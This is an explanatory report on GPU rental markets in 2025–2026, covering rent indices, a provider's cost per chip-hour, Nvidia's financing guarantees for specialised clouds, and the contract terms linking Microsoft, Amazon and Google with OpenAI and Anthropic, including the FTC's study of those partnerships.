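Once the service has regular customers, the start-up can commit for a year or more. It can reserve particular chips or agree to a committed spend, a contractual promise to buy a minimum amount of cloud service over a period. A committed spend usually brings a discount but doesn't necessarily reserve any GPUs. The largest commitments sometimes come with an investment by the cloud provider. In both cases the start-up pays whether or not it has work for the chips.

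Longer leases lower the hourly price, though lately not by much. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that a provider in eastern China asks 84,000 yuan a month for an H100 server on a five-year lease, about 3% less than the 87,000 yuan asked for a one-year lease in the north-west.

A developer who signs a long contract is also betting on future rents. H100s cost around $8 an hour in early 2024, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*, and by October 2025 one-year contracts had fallen to $1.70. A developer who had fixed a price near the peak would have been overpaying by then. Rents have since risen. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* that customers who fixed a price during the past two years now pay less than the market rate, but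 that providers can raise their price when the contract ends. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in November that customers renewing multi-year rentals of H100-generation chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

Developers may have little choice about committing. *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Aran Khanna of Archera, which helps companies manage cloud costs, said at AWS's December conference that AI was forcing customers into multi-year GPU commitments. Khanna sells help with this problem, but the renewal prices support his claim. Developers may also become able to hedge against price rises. In May, the exchange operator ICE and Ornn, which publishes a GPU rental index, announced futures on GPU rents. A developer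 could use these to offset a price rise before its renewal, but they pay out money, so the developer would still have to find the GPUs.

Many start-ups begin with cloud credits, a sum that a provider lets them spend on its services, usually at list prices and before an expiry date. The provider bears the cost of idle chips and gains a customer whose software runs on its systems. The credits' face value can mislead, because $100,000 of credits buys about 12,700 hours on an H100 at the hyperscalers' median price, while the same sum in cash buys about 24,000 hours at a specialised cloud. Problems usually arise when the credits run out, because by then the start-up has built on one provider's tools and may have to pay an egress fee (a charge for moving data out of a cloud) to leave.

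A specialised cloud charges roughly half as much on demand. Lambda, for example, lists the H100 at $3.99. These clouds sell the same kinds of contract as the hyperscalers, so who pays for idle chips again depends on the contract. They offer fewer other services, and many prefer large customers. Newer chips may have no public price. Spheron, which runs a rival GPU marketplace, found that Denvr, a small cloud, offered the H200 only by reservation and Blackwell chips only by quote. The provider's finances are a further risk. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Nvidia’s $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* that yields on CoreWeave's bonds went above 15% in October, which means investors saw a real chance of not being repaid. A customer who has paid a year in advance should find out what happens to the money and the data if the provider fails.

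The start-up could also run its service without renting any GPUs. A managed model service charges by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and the provider bears the risk of idle chips. Whether this is cheaper depends on how busy the start-up would keep rented GPUs. As an illustration, if eight H100s rented for a total of $33 an hour could produce 20 million tokens an hour, a million tokens would cost $1.65 at full load and $16.50 at a tenth of full load. If the managed service charged $5 per million, renting GPUs would be cheaper only if the start-up kept them at least a third busy, and it would also need staff to run them. The managed service becomes expensive when use is heavy and steady, because the bill grows with every request. The start-up also depends on the provider to keep offering the model.

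### How rents moved in 2026

At their lowest in the first quarter, H100 and B200 rents were about 23% below their January level, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), which uses Ornn's prices as analysed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Tunguz reports that the B200 then rose on Ornn's index from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. He links the jumps in price to major AI model releases, because every big release since September 2025 came before or during a jump. But developers release models so often that almost any jump would be near a release.

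Published figures for the full-year rise in rents differ. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives a16z's figures as 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, while the Russian article gives 143%, 111% and 54%. According to Asianet Newsable, a16z also calculated how far rents stood above the level they would have reached if GPUs lost value evenly over six years, and found gaps of 9% to 143%. The Russian article's figures have the same range, from 9% for the old A100 to 143% for the H200, so it probably misreports these gaps as price increases. In both sets of figures, H200 and B200 rents more than doubled and H100 rents rose by at least a third.

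The indices also disagree about how much a GPU costs to rent. Silicon Data put the B200 at just under $5 an hour in January, about twice what Ornn's index showed in early March, and at $5.50 to $5.80 in August. The B200's rent had risen by less than a fifth on Silicon Data's index by August and had more than doubled on Ornn's by October, and the later date can explain only part of this difference.

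Differences in coverage probably explain much of the rest. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average of prices from hyperscalers, specialised clouds, marketplaces and resellers, combined with surveys of contract prices. An index that gives hyperscalers more weight will come out higher. S&P Global Energy now publishes daily US prices for four Nvidia GPUs that separate on-demand from interruptible rental, which should make comparison easier. A buyer who wants to use an index in negotiations needs to know which contracts it covers. Prices for one-year H100 contracts rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, while Ornn's H100 price was falling for part of that time.

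### What an hour costs the provider

A provider's cost per chip-hour has a simple form:

cost per hour = (capital recovery + financing + power + operations) ÷ (8,760 × share of hours sold)

The four items in the first bracket are yearly costs for one chip. Capital recovery is the purchase price divided by the number of years over which the provider writes off the chip, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The following example assumes a chip that costs $50,000 installed and that the provider writes off over five years.

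- Capital recovery is $10,000 a year.
- Financing is $2,500, which corresponds to 10% interest on an average debt of $25,000 as the provider pays off the loan.
- Power is $981, for 1.4 kilowatts all year at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour.
- Operations, meaning staff, repairs and space, are $1,500.

The total cost is $14,981 a year. If the provider sells 70% of the hours in a year, or 6,132 hours, that comes to $2.44 per hour sold. At 90%, it comes to $1.90.

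Actual purchase prices can replace the $50,000 in the example. IntuitionLabs cites guides that put an eight-GPU H100 server at $250,000 to $320,000 in August 2026, or $31,250 to $40,000 per GPU. They put an H200 server at $320,000 to $420,000, or $40,000 to $52,500 per GPU. The table uses the example's figures for power and operations and its financing charge of 5% of the purchase price. Each cell gives the cost per hour with 70% of hours sold, then with 90%.

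| Price per GPU | Three-year life | Five-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $31,250 (H100, low) | $2.36 / $1.83 | $1.68 / $1.31 | $1.51 / $1.17 |
| $40,000 (H100, high; H200, low) | $2.91 / $2.26 | $2.04 / $1.58 | $1.82 / $1.41 |
| $50,000 (illustrative) | $3.53 / $2.75 | $2.44 / $1.90 | $2.17 / $1.69 |
| $52,500 (H200, high) | $3.69 / $2.87 | $2.55 / $1.98 | $2.26 / $1.76 |

These server prices leave out the building and most of the network, so the H100 and H200 rows are on the low side.

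Electricity prices affect the cost of an hour less than their prominence in public debate suggests. In the illustrative example, with 70% of hours sold, doubling the electricity price adds 16 cents an hour. Raising the share of hours sold to 90% saves 54 cents, and cutting the chip's life from six years to three adds $1.36. Raising the provider's interest rate from 10%, roughly what investors demanded on CoreWeave's bonds in October, to 15% adds 20 cents.

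The chip's working life is therefore the most important number in the calculation, and also the least certain. Many cloud companies assume six years. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that financial analysts were still criticising this assumption in late 2025, when most observers expected rents for older chips to collapse as new ones arrived. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports that others thought about three years was right. The investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of fraud, claiming that they exaggerated how long their equipment would last in order to understate depreciation.

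Rents in 2026 were evidence against the critics. The A100, a GPU from 2020, cost more to rent in October than in January, which would be odd for a machine at the end of its useful life. But the higher rents came during a shortage, and a chip bought in 2026 has to earn money in 2031, when supply may be very different. If a provider writes off a $50,000 chip evenly over six years but nobody wants it after four, the provider still has $16,667 of it on its books. The choice of accounting life changes when the loss appears, but not the cash that the chip brings in.

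### Where the profit lies

Nvidia keeps the largest and safest share of the profit. In the quarter to October 2026, its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8%. Its operating income was $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, so it kept 67% of revenue after also paying for research and staff. It expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% in the following quarter as it ships more Rubin systems.

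Hyperscalers don't report a separate margin for rented accelerators, but the cost formula gives a rough estimate. The next table assumes that the provider paid $40,000 for an H100 and sells 70% of on-demand hours and 90% of hours under contract.

| Contract | Price per hour | Margin, five-year life | Margin, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler, on demand | $7.89 | 74% | 63% |
| Specialised cloud, on demand | $4.17 | 51% | 30% |
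| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | 33% | 4% |
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | 7% | −33% |

Actual margins are lower, since the calculation leaves out buildings, sales staff and negotiated discounts. It also uses the hyperscaler's list price, which few of its big customers pay. Even so, a hyperscaler selling at list price could earn a margin close to Nvidia's, while a specialised cloud that signed its contracts at the low point in 2025 makes money only if its chips last. Nvidia faces less risk because it has already been paid, however many hours the provider sells.

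The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of an hour's cost goes to Nvidia as profit. Jensen Huang estimates that Nvidia could capture about 70% of the cost of an AI data centre, which would be $35,000 of the illustrative $50,000. At Nvidia's average margin, about $26,000 of that would be gross profit. Spread over five years at 70% use, this comes to 85 cents of the $2.44 hourly cost. The true amount could well be lower, because the 70% figure for Nvidia's share is a seller's estimate.

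Buying in bulk lowers costs throughout the supply chain, but small customers get little of the benefit. SemiAnalysis estimates that in 2027 SK Hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit for high-bandwidth memory, and AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google $3.70 to $4.10, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. Nvidia would pay about a fifth less than these companies, which are also very large. Its gross margins are above 70%, so it is under little pressure to pass the saving on.

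The hyperscalers buy the most chips, yet their median on-demand price is almost 90% above that of the specialised clouds. Some customers pay the higher price because their data and other software are already there, or because their company has approved only one supplier. If a provider received a 10% discount on the illustrative chip and passed it on in full, the hourly price would fall by only 20 cents. A small customer can usually save far more by changing the type of contract or the provider.

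Companies that rent GPUs to sell model output, by contrast, can face falling prices and rising rents. Kress said in November that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May. After such a fall, a seller has to produce about two and a half times as many tokens to earn the same revenue from an hour of GPU time. Rents for the B300, a later Blackwell chip, have risen by about 60% since its introduction. A seller whose rent also rose that much would need about four times as many tokens to cover the same share of its rent. Better software and newer chips can deliver gains of that size, and Kress claims far larger ones for Rubin. A company that runs an old model on old chips at a newly set rent will struggle.

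### Who gets chips in a shortage

Nvidia was still short of chips in 2026. On the most natural reading of Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Jump Overnight On Nvidia’s Blowout Q2*, Kress told investors in August that customers' forecasts pointed to growth of around 100% in the following year, but that Nvidia expected to deliver about 70% because of supply limits. Some customers will therefore get less than they want. Neither Nvidia nor the cloud providers publish the order in which they supply customers, so the available evidence comes from bookings, failed deals and press reports.

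The evidence is strongest that customers who commit early get compute first. SemiAnalysis found earlier in the year that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Large customers also have an advantage, partly because it is easier to plan a data centre around a large order. TradingPedia, citing Reuters, reports that Amazon had arranged by March to receive a million Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2027.

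Existing customers also have an advantage over newcomers, because they can renew before the provider advertises their GPUs. Those who agreed to pay up to double for their old GPUs kept them, so those GPUs never reached the open market.

Small customers who need chips at short notice usually wait, and a high bid may not help. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* describes a customer who, in early September, offered 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server for a three-month rental, well above the highest rent in the region, and found nothing. This is only one failed deal, and China's market is unusual because US export controls limit its supply. But providers elsewhere have the same reason to turn down a three-month customer when another will sign for two years. Being flexible about the chip model and location may help more than offering a higher price. Another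 customer in the same market wanted 16 H100 servers but was willing to take 10 H200 servers instead, in any location.

Favouritism by the chip maker is harder to establish. Analysts at SemiAnalysis believe that Nvidia informally gives SK Group, the parent of its memory supplier, preferential access to GPUs. This is an outside estimate about an unwritten deal, and it deserves little weight without confirmation. The Wall Street Journal reported a stronger claim, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. Nvidia reportedly told some of the clouds it supports that they could rent its GPUs only to customers it had approved, and it preferred to spread capacity across several smaller AI companies instead of letting one large customer take most of it.

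If the report is right, Nvidia's influence might help small developers, who would otherwise lose out to a single big tenant. It would also let Nvidia affect which developers can grow. Some cloud providers objected, and the report describes worries inside Nvidia about competition law. Nvidia denied that it had paused the programme, but the statement it gave Tom's Hardware doesn't address the approvals.

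### How Nvidia supports specialised clouds

A specialised cloud provider has to buy its chips and secure a building long before its customers start paying. Lenders traditionally want one reliable customer to sign for most of the site before they lend. A provider that hopes to serve many small developers can't offer them such a customer, and Nvidia helps in several ways.

A chip maker can buy shares in a cloud provider, and the money covers the part of the cost that lenders won't. It can guarantee the provider's lease, so that the landlord gets paid if the provider defaults. It can also give a provider early access to new products. Nebius, for example, will be the first customer for Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, a system for running models.

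The newest method is the take-or-pay commitment, a promise to rent capacity that Nvidia introduced in the July quarter. In an invented example, Nvidia guarantees a cloud $400 million a year for part of a site. If the cloud can rent that part out for only $300 million, Nvidia pays the missing $100 million. If the cloud earns $600 million, Nvidia takes a share of the extra $200 million. In either case, the lender can count on the cloud receiving at least $400 million. Kress said that Nvidia gets "paid twice", once for the hardware and again through the rent.

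NDTV Profit's *Explained*, drawing on Goldman Sachs research, gives the example of Firmus, which is building a campus in Batam, Indonesia, for 170,000 Nvidia accelerators. The campus should open in 2027 and 2028. Nvidia will earn money from the chips and receive a share of the cloud revenue from the capacity it supports. Under an older arrangement, Nvidia has agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until April 2032, starting with an order of $6.3 billion.

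Nvidia's take-or-pay commitments to specialised clouds came to a maximum of $32 billion in October 2026, down from $36 billion in July. Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026) explains that a commitment takes effect only if the cloud finds its own financing and installs working equipment that Nvidia accepts. Nvidia can reduce or cancel the commitment if the cloud falls behind.

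A larger figure, more than $170 billion "on the line" for specialised clouds, comes from the news site The Information and appears in Parekh's article. It combines $7 billion of investments with $164.5 billion of guarantees and commitments. According to Tom's Hardware's breakdown of Nvidia's July accounts, about $105 billion of the guarantees and commitments is for the Ohio campus that OpenAI will lease, and another $20 billion is for data-centre leases that Nvidia expects to pass on to others. About $46.5 billion clearly supports specialised clouds: $36 billion in take-or-pay commitments, $3.5 billion in lease guarantees and the $7 billion of investments.

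Daniel Newman, head of the research firm Futurum Group, sees the support for specialised clouds as Nvidia's biggest sustained bet, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. Nvidia is helping to build large clouds that, unlike AWS or Google, won't design chips to replace its own. Nvidia expects the specialised clouds it works with to have eight gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026, up from three a year earlier. Their on-demand prices are about half the hyperscalers', so customers gain from the competition.

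Critics call the same deals circular. Nvidia invests in a cloud provider or guarantees its income, which helps the provider raise money to buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia records the sale immediately but bears the cost of a guarantee only if something goes wrong. It also rents from cloud providers and has promised to spend $28 billion on their services, though it uses that capacity to design chips and develop models. Within Nvidia, Kress reportedly questioned how the company chose the businesses it supported and what it would earn from them, and had Nvidia's first planned commitment to the Ohio campus cut by half.

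So far the evidence suggests that demand is real. Rents rose while new capacity was opening, and up to 25 October Nvidia had made no payments on its guarantees. If the clouds had bought chips that nobody wanted, rents would have fallen and Nvidia would have had to pay. Nvidia's $32 billion of commitments is also small relative to its sales. Spread evenly over six years, it comes to a little over $5 billion a year, while Nvidia sold $47.5 billion of data-centre products to specialised clouds, industrial companies and enterprises in a single quarter. This comparison somewhat understates the guarantees' effect on sales, because a guarantee on part of a site can help secure loans for all of it.

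Specialised clouds will face a harder test when the supply of compute catches up with demand. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, predicts that in two years these companies will sell for less than the valuations at which they raise money today. If rents fell far enough to cause that, Nvidia would owe money on its guarantees just as its sales were weakening, and the clouds it supports might be unable to repay their loans. The two readings are therefore compatible, because Nvidia's support has created competitors for the hyperscalers, but few of them have shown that they could survive a fall in rents without it.

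Kress, then interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, signalled in November that Nvidia would be more selective and would concentrate on helping with land, power and buildings. Libnanews reports that the board reinstated Huang on 22 November, so her stricter line may not last. Either way, the guarantees do little to protect a start-up that rents from a supported cloud, because they cover the lender and the landlord. If the cloud fails, the start-up still has to find GPUs elsewhere.

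## Reading the deals between cloud providers and model developers

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have each invested in a model developer that rents their accelerators, sells models through their clouds and competes with their own AI products. Until October 2026, outsiders knew about these deals mainly from press releases and leaks. That month, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file in the United States before selling shares to the public, and attached several of the contracts.

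A partnership of this kind usually consists of several contracts signed over several years, and a later contract may cancel a right that press reports still mention. It helps to put the contracts in date order and look for the same eight clauses in each.

| Clause | What to find out | Possible effect on competition | Possible help to a young developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity or debt | Whether the provider holds shares, a loan it can swap for shares, or an option to invest later | The provider gains when this developer wins, so it has less reason to help the developer's rivals | Pays for compute before there are customers |
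| Committed spend | The minimum, the deadline and who pays for a shortfall | Takes future demand away from other clouds | Gives the provider a reason to build capacity for it |
| Exclusivity or first refusal | Whether it covers buying compute, selling models or both | Shuts out rival clouds or discourages their bids | Can bring investment that no provider would make for a shared customer |
| Revenue share | Who pays whom, on which sales, and up to what limit | May make sales through other clouds less profitable | Payments fall when sales fall, unlike loan repayments |
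| Rights to the models | Which models, until when, and whether others can have them too | The provider can sell the developer's work in competition with it | Brings in customers without a large sales force |
| Confidential information | Who at the provider sees prices, plans and technical details | A competitor learns what the developer will do next | Engineers can fit the model and the chip to each other |
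| Governance | Votes, board seats, vetoes and consultation rights | The provider could block a deal with its rival | Reassures an investor enough to put money in early |
| Exit | Who can leave, when and at what cost | A long term prolongs the effect of every other clause | Secures supply during a shortage |

A right of first refusal lets the provider match a rival's offer before the developer accepts it. This restricts the developer less than exclusivity does, but if a rival spends months planning a data centre and the provider then matches its offer, the rival has wasted that work and may not bid next time.

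Committed spend can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer has promised one cloud $5 billion this year and has used only $4 billion. A smaller cloud offers to do the last $1 billion of work for $700 million. The developer would still owe the first cloud the remaining $1 billion, so accepting the offer would add $700 million to its costs, and the smaller cloud could match the first on price only by charging nothing.

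IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* compares Reuters' figure for Anthropic's planned spending, at least $518 billion, with MarketWatch's figure of $807 billion. The two figures cover different periods and mix fixed debts with possible spending, so they can't be added together or subtracted from each other.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its only cloud provider and the only other company that could sell OpenAI's technology to businesses. Microsoft's investment later grew to about $13.8 billion. The two companies ended the exclusivity in stages, which they announced over 15 months.

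| Date | Where OpenAI could get compute | Which clouds could sell its models |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Azure | Azure |
| January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declined to supply new capacity | Azure |
| October 2025 | Any cloud | Azure, for access through OpenAI's programming interface |
| April 2026 | Any cloud, with Azure as the primary partner | Any cloud |

Microsoft's exclusivity over OpenAI's new compute ended in January 2025, when Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal instead. Its exclusivity over sales ended on 27 April 2026. OpenAI and Amazon announced their $38 billion AWS agreement in November 2025, days after Microsoft gave up first refusal. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* wrongly lists that agreement among the results of the April 2026 change.

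The two companies expanded that agreement by $100 billion over eight years in February 2026, when Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI made AWS the only outside cloud allowed to distribute Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in companies, while it was still negotiating its way out of an earlier exclusivity deal. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft's alliance fractures as cloud exclusivity deal ends*, the Amazon deal had caused enough friction for a legal fight to seem possible.

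Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published in April, OpenAI's products ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to others. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes as given in exchange for ending exclusivity.

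OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. Quartz (2026), citing a CNBC source, reports that the share is 20% until 2030, with a cap on the total. HotHardware puts the cap at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion of revenue. Neither company has confirmed the 20%. If it applies to all of OpenAI's sales, Microsoft earns money even when a customer buys OpenAI's models from AWS.

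Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, and later funding has reduced that share. Its formal governance rights were always weaker than its investment would suggest. It took a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board after the board briefly dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, and gave it up the following July. Microsoft had more influence over OpenAI through being the only place it could run its models than through these formal rights.

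The licence shows how one clause can both help and harm a developer. It let Microsoft put OpenAI's models into products that businesses already used, when OpenAI was a small laboratory with few customers. It also gave Microsoft years of experience with those models, and Microsoft now sells seven of its own under the MAI brand. Microsoft says it trained the main one, MAI-Thinking-1, without output from OpenAI's models.

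### Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon first agreed to invest in Anthropic in 2023, committing up to $4 billion. Published figures for its total investment differ. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports $13 billion invested and an option to invest another $20 billion, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports about $18 billion invested and up to $15 billion still to come. Both add up to $33 billion, so the figures probably differ because Amazon has already paid the first $5 billion of the $20 billion.

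The remaining $15 billion comes in three equal parts, each tied to a target for computing capacity, so Anthropic gets more of Amazon's money as it takes more compute. Part of Amazon's holding is in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. These notes distort Anthropic's accounts because accounting rules treat a rise in their value as a loss for the borrower. This non-cash loss made up $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026.

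In return, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on AWS by April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract. Anthropic's agreement to rent SpaceX's Colossus capacity was initially much easier to leave. Inter Capital describes a deal worth up to $45 billion that either side could end with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's commitment to SpaceX has since grown to $120.5 billion, so the exit terms may have changed too.

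Amazon has few governance rights in Anthropic. The contract limits its stake to 12%, its shares carry no votes, and it has no director or observer on the board. Its influence is more likely to come from supplying compute and selling Claude. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each keep a fee when they sell Claude, and those sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

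That fee may have risen steeply. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calculates from the 2025 accounts that the clouds kept about 16 cents of every dollar of sales made through them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion, so about $7.8 billion of it came through the clouds. Its fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If the clouds received all of that increase, it would equal about 35 cents per dollar of sales made through them. Some of the increase went to other partners, but the clouds' cut could have stayed at 16 cents only if those partners received more than half of it.

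Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that the cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, that they might favour their own models, and that its dependence on a few suppliers could affect its access to compute. Companies list risks broadly in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But the concern that cloud providers might favour their own models has some basis, because AWS now sells its own model alongside Claude.

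### Google and Anthropic

Google also invested in Anthropic in 2023. Unlike Amazon, it supplies its chips, called TPUs, to Anthropic through other companies as well as through its own cloud. Anthropic has committed $121.3 billion to Google through 2033, according to its amended public filing. The first public version, filed a week earlier on 26 October, gave $114.5 billion. Anthropic expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU capacity from Google and other providers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031.

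Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic has blacked out the revenue targets in the published contract, along with the price of the chips and the capacity units behind Amazon's payments. Outsiders can therefore see that the money is conditional but can't judge how hard the conditions are to meet.

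The most unusual financing comes from Broadcom, Google's partner in designing TPUs. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent that an Anthropic subsidiary owes it for equipment. Interest, normally 9% a year, is added to the debt each quarter. At that rate, a $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56 billion. This lets a developer use chips long before it can pay for them, and it commits future revenue to a supplier.

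Google, like Amazon, has invested in Anthropic without gaining ordinary voting power. Anthropic created a class of non-voting stock held mainly by its strategic partners, and a share generally regains voting rights only when the partner sells it to an unrelated buyer. Alphabet, Google's parent company, joined Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC in privately buying $26 billion of shares when Anthropic went public in November.

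### Who has promised what, and which models each cloud sells

| Developer | To Microsoft | To Amazon | To Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $250 billion (announced October 2025) | $38 billion, plus $100 billion over eight years | Amount unpublished |
| Anthropic | $44.9 billion | $110.0 billion by April 2036 | $121.3 billion through 2033 |

OpenAI also has a reported $300 billion arrangement with Oracle. The figures for Anthropic are minimums from its amended filing, and those for OpenAI come from announcements, which generally omit the conditions under which a commitment lapses. Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft began at $30 billion in November 2025, alongside a Microsoft investment of up to $5 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

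The three clouds' catalogues now overlap a good deal. Azure sells OpenAI's models, Claude and Microsoft's MAI models. Amazon Bedrock sells Claude, OpenAI's models and Amazon's Ergo. Google Cloud sells Claude and Google's own Gemini. When OpenAI announced its flagship GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it named both Azure and Bedrock as places to get it. Microsoft's right to have OpenAI's products first may therefore be worth little, although Azure customers could have got the model slightly earlier.

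### Following $10 billion around the circle

Critics call these deals circular, as they do Nvidia's support for specialised clouds. In a simple example with no tax and all payments in cash, a cloud provider pays $10 billion for a 10% stake in a developer, which must spend $8 billion of the money on the provider's cloud services over four years. Those services cost the provider $4.8 billion to supply.

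| | Cloud provider | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| At signing | Pays $10 billion and records shares worth $10 billion | Receives $10 billion and gives up 10% of its equity |
| Over four years | Receives $8 billion, records it as revenue and spends $4.8 billion | Pays $8 billion and records it as a cost |
| At the end | Has $6.8 billion less cash, has made $3.2 billion in operating profit and still owns the shares | Has $2 billion of the money left, and whatever it built with the compute |

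The provider has in effect bought its stake with $2 billion in cash and $8 billion of computing. If its chips would otherwise have sat idle, the stake cost it $6.8 billion. If other customers were waiting to pay full price, as many were in 2026, the stake cost it the whole $10 billion, because it turned away $8 billion of sales to serve this developer.

The revenue is real, because the provider delivered a service and was paid for it, but it is weaker evidence of demand than revenue from a customer who pays from its own earnings. Suppose the provider's cloud sales rise from $100 billion to $112 billion in the first year, including $2 billion from the developer. Without that $2 billion, sales would have grown 10% instead of 12%. If the developer spends the same amount in the second year, it again contributes $2 billion to sales but adds nothing to growth.

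The shares can also raise the provider's reported profit without bringing in cash. If new investors value the developer at twice as much, the provider's stake is worth $20 billion on paper, and the provider may report a $10 billion gain, depending on the accounting method. That gain appears outside the cloud division's results, so a reader who looks only at total profit may mistake it for profit from renting out chips.

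Something close to this example happened in 2023, according to *Future in motion* (Muppidi and Huang), when Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which spent much of it on their clouds. It is harder to establish how much of a cloud's revenue depends on investors, because developers pool the money they get from investors and customers. One rough test is whether the developer's customers pay it enough to cover its compute costs.

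Anthropic's revenue did not cover its compute costs in the first half of 2025, but it did a year later. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives revenue of $1.16 billion and compute costs of $2.33 billion for the earlier period, so at least half of the compute bill had to come from investors or lenders. In the first half of 2026, revenue was $16.29 billion and compute cost $8.95 billion.

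The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute, falls due within 12 months. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion is equivalent to $67.8 billion a year, and it has other bills to pay from that. It had $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments before the share sale, so it can afford the gap, but revenue would have to keep growing to close it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time.

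OpenAI was further from covering its costs in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites leaked accounts showing revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. On those figures, OpenAI owed Microsoft more than it earned from all its customers. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, far more than the $13.8 billion it had invested since 2019, so its investment can't have funded all of that revenue. Much of the outside money flowing between the two companies came from other investors.

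In the quarter to September 2026, Microsoft booked $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI, almost 11% of its total, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Microsoft doesn't publish how much of this was rent for Azure and how much was its share of OpenAI's revenue, so outsiders can't calculate how much OpenAI added to Azure's growth. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, about two months of that revenue.

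Backlogs, the contracted sales that a cloud provider has yet to deliver, are even further from being cash. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) explains that Anthropic must pay its three cloud providers at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but that it pays only as they deliver it. A provider whose building is late therefore has a large backlog but no revenue from it.

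### The FTC's study

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had access to contracts that the public couldn't see. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency compel answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff put the total investment in the three partnerships at more than $20 billion.

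The staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The cloud providers had gained shares in the developers or in their revenue, along with varying rights to be consulted, exercise some control and exclude competitors. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud, as in the $10 billion example. The providers also received technical and business information that their competitors might not be able to get.

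The staff warned that the partnerships could affect other companies' access to compute and skilled engineers, make it more costly for the developers to change clouds, and give the providers an information advantage over rivals. The staff did not measure whether any developer had failed to get chips or paid more for them, and they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

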